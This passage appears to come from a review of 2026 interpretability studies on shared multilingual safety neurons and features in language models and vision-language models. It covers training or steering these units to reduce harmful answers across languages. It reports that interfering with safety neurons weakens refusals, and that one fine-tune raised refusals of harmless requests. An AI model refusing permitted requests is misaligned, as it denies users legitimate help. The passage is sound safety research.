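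The sets in Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, can be compared with chance more directly. The researchers selected feed-forward coordinates that were more active on harmful than on harmless prompts, taking the top 5,000 in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. (The reported percentages suggest that they counted the two branches of each gated neuron separately.) In Qwen3 8B, each set contained 0.57% of the coordinates, and 0.12%, or about 1,060 coordinates, were in all six sets. Six independent random sets would have

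5,000 × 0.0057⁵ ≈ 0.00000003

coordinates in common. For chance to produce 1,060, all six sets would have to come from the same pool of about 6,800 coordinates. Leaving out one language enlarged the intersection by 4% to 18%, averaged over three models, whereas leaving out an independent random set would enlarge it about 175 times.

Most selected coordinates are shared by some languages but not all. The six sets together cover 1.35% of Qwen3's coordinates, so a selected coordinate belongs to 2.5 languages on average, and only 9% belong to all six. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average is 3.6 languages, and 16% belong to all six. Two languages therefore share, on average, at least about 40% of each language's 5,000 coordinates in Qwen3 and more than half in Llama.

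These results don't show that the shared coordinates cause refusals. The harmful prompts were translations of one another, so a coordinate that responds to weapons or fraud would be more active on them in every language. Testing harmless questions on the same subjects, such as how a museum preserves old swords, would help distinguish coordinates that respond to the topic from those involved in refusal.

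### Extending safety to more languages

If languages share safety units, training those units should improve refusals in several languages at once. Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons, on 802 harmful prompts paired with refusals, in English and in translation. They hoped the model would learn to use these neurons, which already worked in English, for the other languages too.

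The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that received harmful answers, averaged over seven languages in MultiJail, a multilingual safety test. For comparison, the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and trained a model on English data alone.

| Model | Before | English safety neurons | Random neurons | English data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
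| Qwen3 8B | 19.9 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 23.5 |

Selecting neurons helps, but in Llama and Gemma, training random neurons achieved more than 60% of the same reduction. Much of the benefit in these two models therefore comes from the training data rather than the choice of neurons. Training on English data alone made Gemma considerably less safe, so the translations mattered too.

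The benefit extended to languages without training data. With Bengali left out of Llama's training, harmful answers in Bengali still fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test and from 72.9% to 15.2% on another.

It is less certain that the trained neurons were specific to safety. More than 90% of the units prominent on ordinary prompts were also prominent on harmful ones, so removing these shared units should leave only about a twentieth of the 3% first selected for English. But the paper reports training 0.51% of Llama's parameters. Attention matrices hold about a sixth of the model's parameters, so 3% of them would be about 0.50% of the model. The trained set therefore seems to have been about as large as the selection before the general-purpose neurons were removed.

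Xie and colleagues tested more directly whether sharing the units matters. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable correction to a weight matrix, and restricted its effect to different sets of coordinates. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers in the six languages, followed by accuracy on multilingual mathematics problems.

| Coordinates trained | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
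|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 / 56.0 | 26.5 / 47.0 |
| All | 5.5 / 44.4 | 4.7 / 38.1 |
| Selected for any of the six languages | 6.4 / 58.5 | 4.9 / 46.2 |
| Shared by all six | 7.5 / 58.0 | 5.3 / 46.1 |
| Selected for English, same number as shared | 8.3 / 45.0 | 6.8 / 43.9 |

In both models, training the English coordinates achieved more than 90% of the reduction that training the shared ones did. Some of the English coordinates are probably also in the shared set, which would make the two rows more alike. Using shared coordinates made a bigger difference to mathematics, at least in Qwen3, where training the English coordinates lowered the score by 11 points and training the shared ones didn't lower it.

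The shared coordinates also helped reduce harmful answers in Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, which were not used to find them. The rate of harmful answers fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3.

They obtained a smaller improvement without any training. They recorded the average values of the shared coordinates while a model wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added these values while it processed other languages. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Adding equally large values to random coordinates would show how much of the reduction depends on which coordinates are selected.

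Several studies also found that interfering with safety neurons weakened refusals far more than interfering with random neurons. However, the shared neurons accounted for most of the effect in some studies and well under half in others.

### Where in the model languages share safety features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for sharing across languages in each layer, using SAE features instead of neurons. In three models and eight languages, they selected the five features per layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one. Languages shared these features most in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and in the late layers of Qwen2.5 7B, where Indonesian and Vietnamese reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.60. The features predicted harmful and harmless answers best in the late layers of all three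 models, even in Llama and Gemma, where sharing peaked earlier.

English shared the fewest features with other languages in the late layers. In Llama's late layers, its similarity with any other language was at most 0.033. With five features per language, one shared feature gives a similarity of 0.11, so 0.033 is equivalent to about three shared features over ten layers. This is in some tension with *Who Transfers Safety?*, which uses English as the anchor. But with only five features per language, small differences in ranking can change the overlap, since a feature that ranks fifth in one language and sixth in another counts as unshared.

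The directions of safety features can also resemble those of features that identify the language. In the late layers, the average cosine similarity between harm features and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. Suppressing harm features in Hindi reduced harmful answers in all three models. Llama and Qwen often switched to another language as well, while Gemma continued to write Hindi.

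Another experiment replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. The two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.03 in Llama, 0.22 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen, and the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 0.4, 5 and 61 percentage points respectively. Three models would appear in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so this result is suggestive at best. Choosing features at right angles to the language features kept the output in Vietnamese but reduced harmful answers by 12% instead of 20%.

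Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the universality of safety features depends on the model. It may also depend on the autoencoder, since they trained their own sparse autoencoders for Llama and Qwen but used existing ones of a different type for Gemma, the model with the least entanglement.

Kompella and Mahajan found a similar pattern without SAEs in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through a few of 128 feed-forward blocks, called experts, per layer. They listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harmful prompts in each language. The lists for English and the Indian languages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.43 in layer 11 and 0.03 in the last layer, which is about the level of chance (0.04).

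They infer that the model recognizes harm in a way shared across languages but writes refusals with separate experts for each language. The first claim has good support, since adding the harm direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The second has weaker support because the method always lists ten experts. If no expert in the last layer responded to harm, the lists would be random and their overlap would also be at chance. Comparing lists from two halves of the English prompts would distinguish these cases.

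They also found that in Sarvam-30B, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was almost at right angles to the one that separates refusals from compliance. Wang and colleagues computed their universal refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so the direction that languages share may mainly represent the recognition of harm, which then leads to a refusal.

### Harm in a picture and harm in the text

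In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward neurons using harmful requests in ten languages. In some requests the harm lay mainly in the image, and in others mainly in the text. They report moderate overlap between the safety neurons for different languages, and between those for the two kinds of request.

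In Qwen3-VL 8B, languages with more safety neurons had fewer harmful answers, with correlations of −0.81 for harmful pictures and −0.70 for harmful text. The method takes a fixed number of neurons that are prominent on harmful requests and removes those also prominent on harmless ones. A high count therefore means that the model responds very differently to the two kinds of request, as one would expect wherever it refuses reliably, but not necessarily that it has more neurons devoted to safety in that language.

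Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, went further and trained the shared neurons. In each of six languages, they identified the neurons selected for both harmful pictures and harmful text. They then kept those selected in English and at least one other language, so "shared across languages" can mean shared by only two. They trained these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English safety data alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers across ten languages, with results for harmful pictures before the slash and for harmful text after it.

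| Model | Before | Shared neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.1 / 29.3 | 4.9 / 5.6 | 17.7 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.6 / 16.2 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 12.4 / 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30.7 / 19.6 | 10.0 / 6.9 | 19.3 / 12.4 |

Training random neurons in the same layers achieved 49% to 63% of the reduction, so choosing which neurons to train accounts for roughly the other half. The improvement also extended to Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, which the researchers had not used to select or train neurons. For harmful pictures in these languages, the rate of harmful answers fell from 30.5% to 3.2% in Gemma and from 35.2% to 13.0% in Qwen.

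The random control shows that the selected neurons are better targets than random ones, but not that they are better because they are shared. Testing that would require training an equal number of safety neurons that respond only to harmful pictures, or only in one language. Fei Shen is also an author of all four papers on shared safety neurons, so the papers are not independent of one another.

Training a model to give fewer harmful answers can also make it refuse more harmless requests. Of 218 harmless requests, Qwen refused 15 before the shared-neuron training in *One Anchor for All* and 14 after it, but Gemma's refusals rose from 4 to 20. Full fine-tuning raised Gemma's refusals to 19, so restricting training to shared neurons did not prevent the problem in that model.
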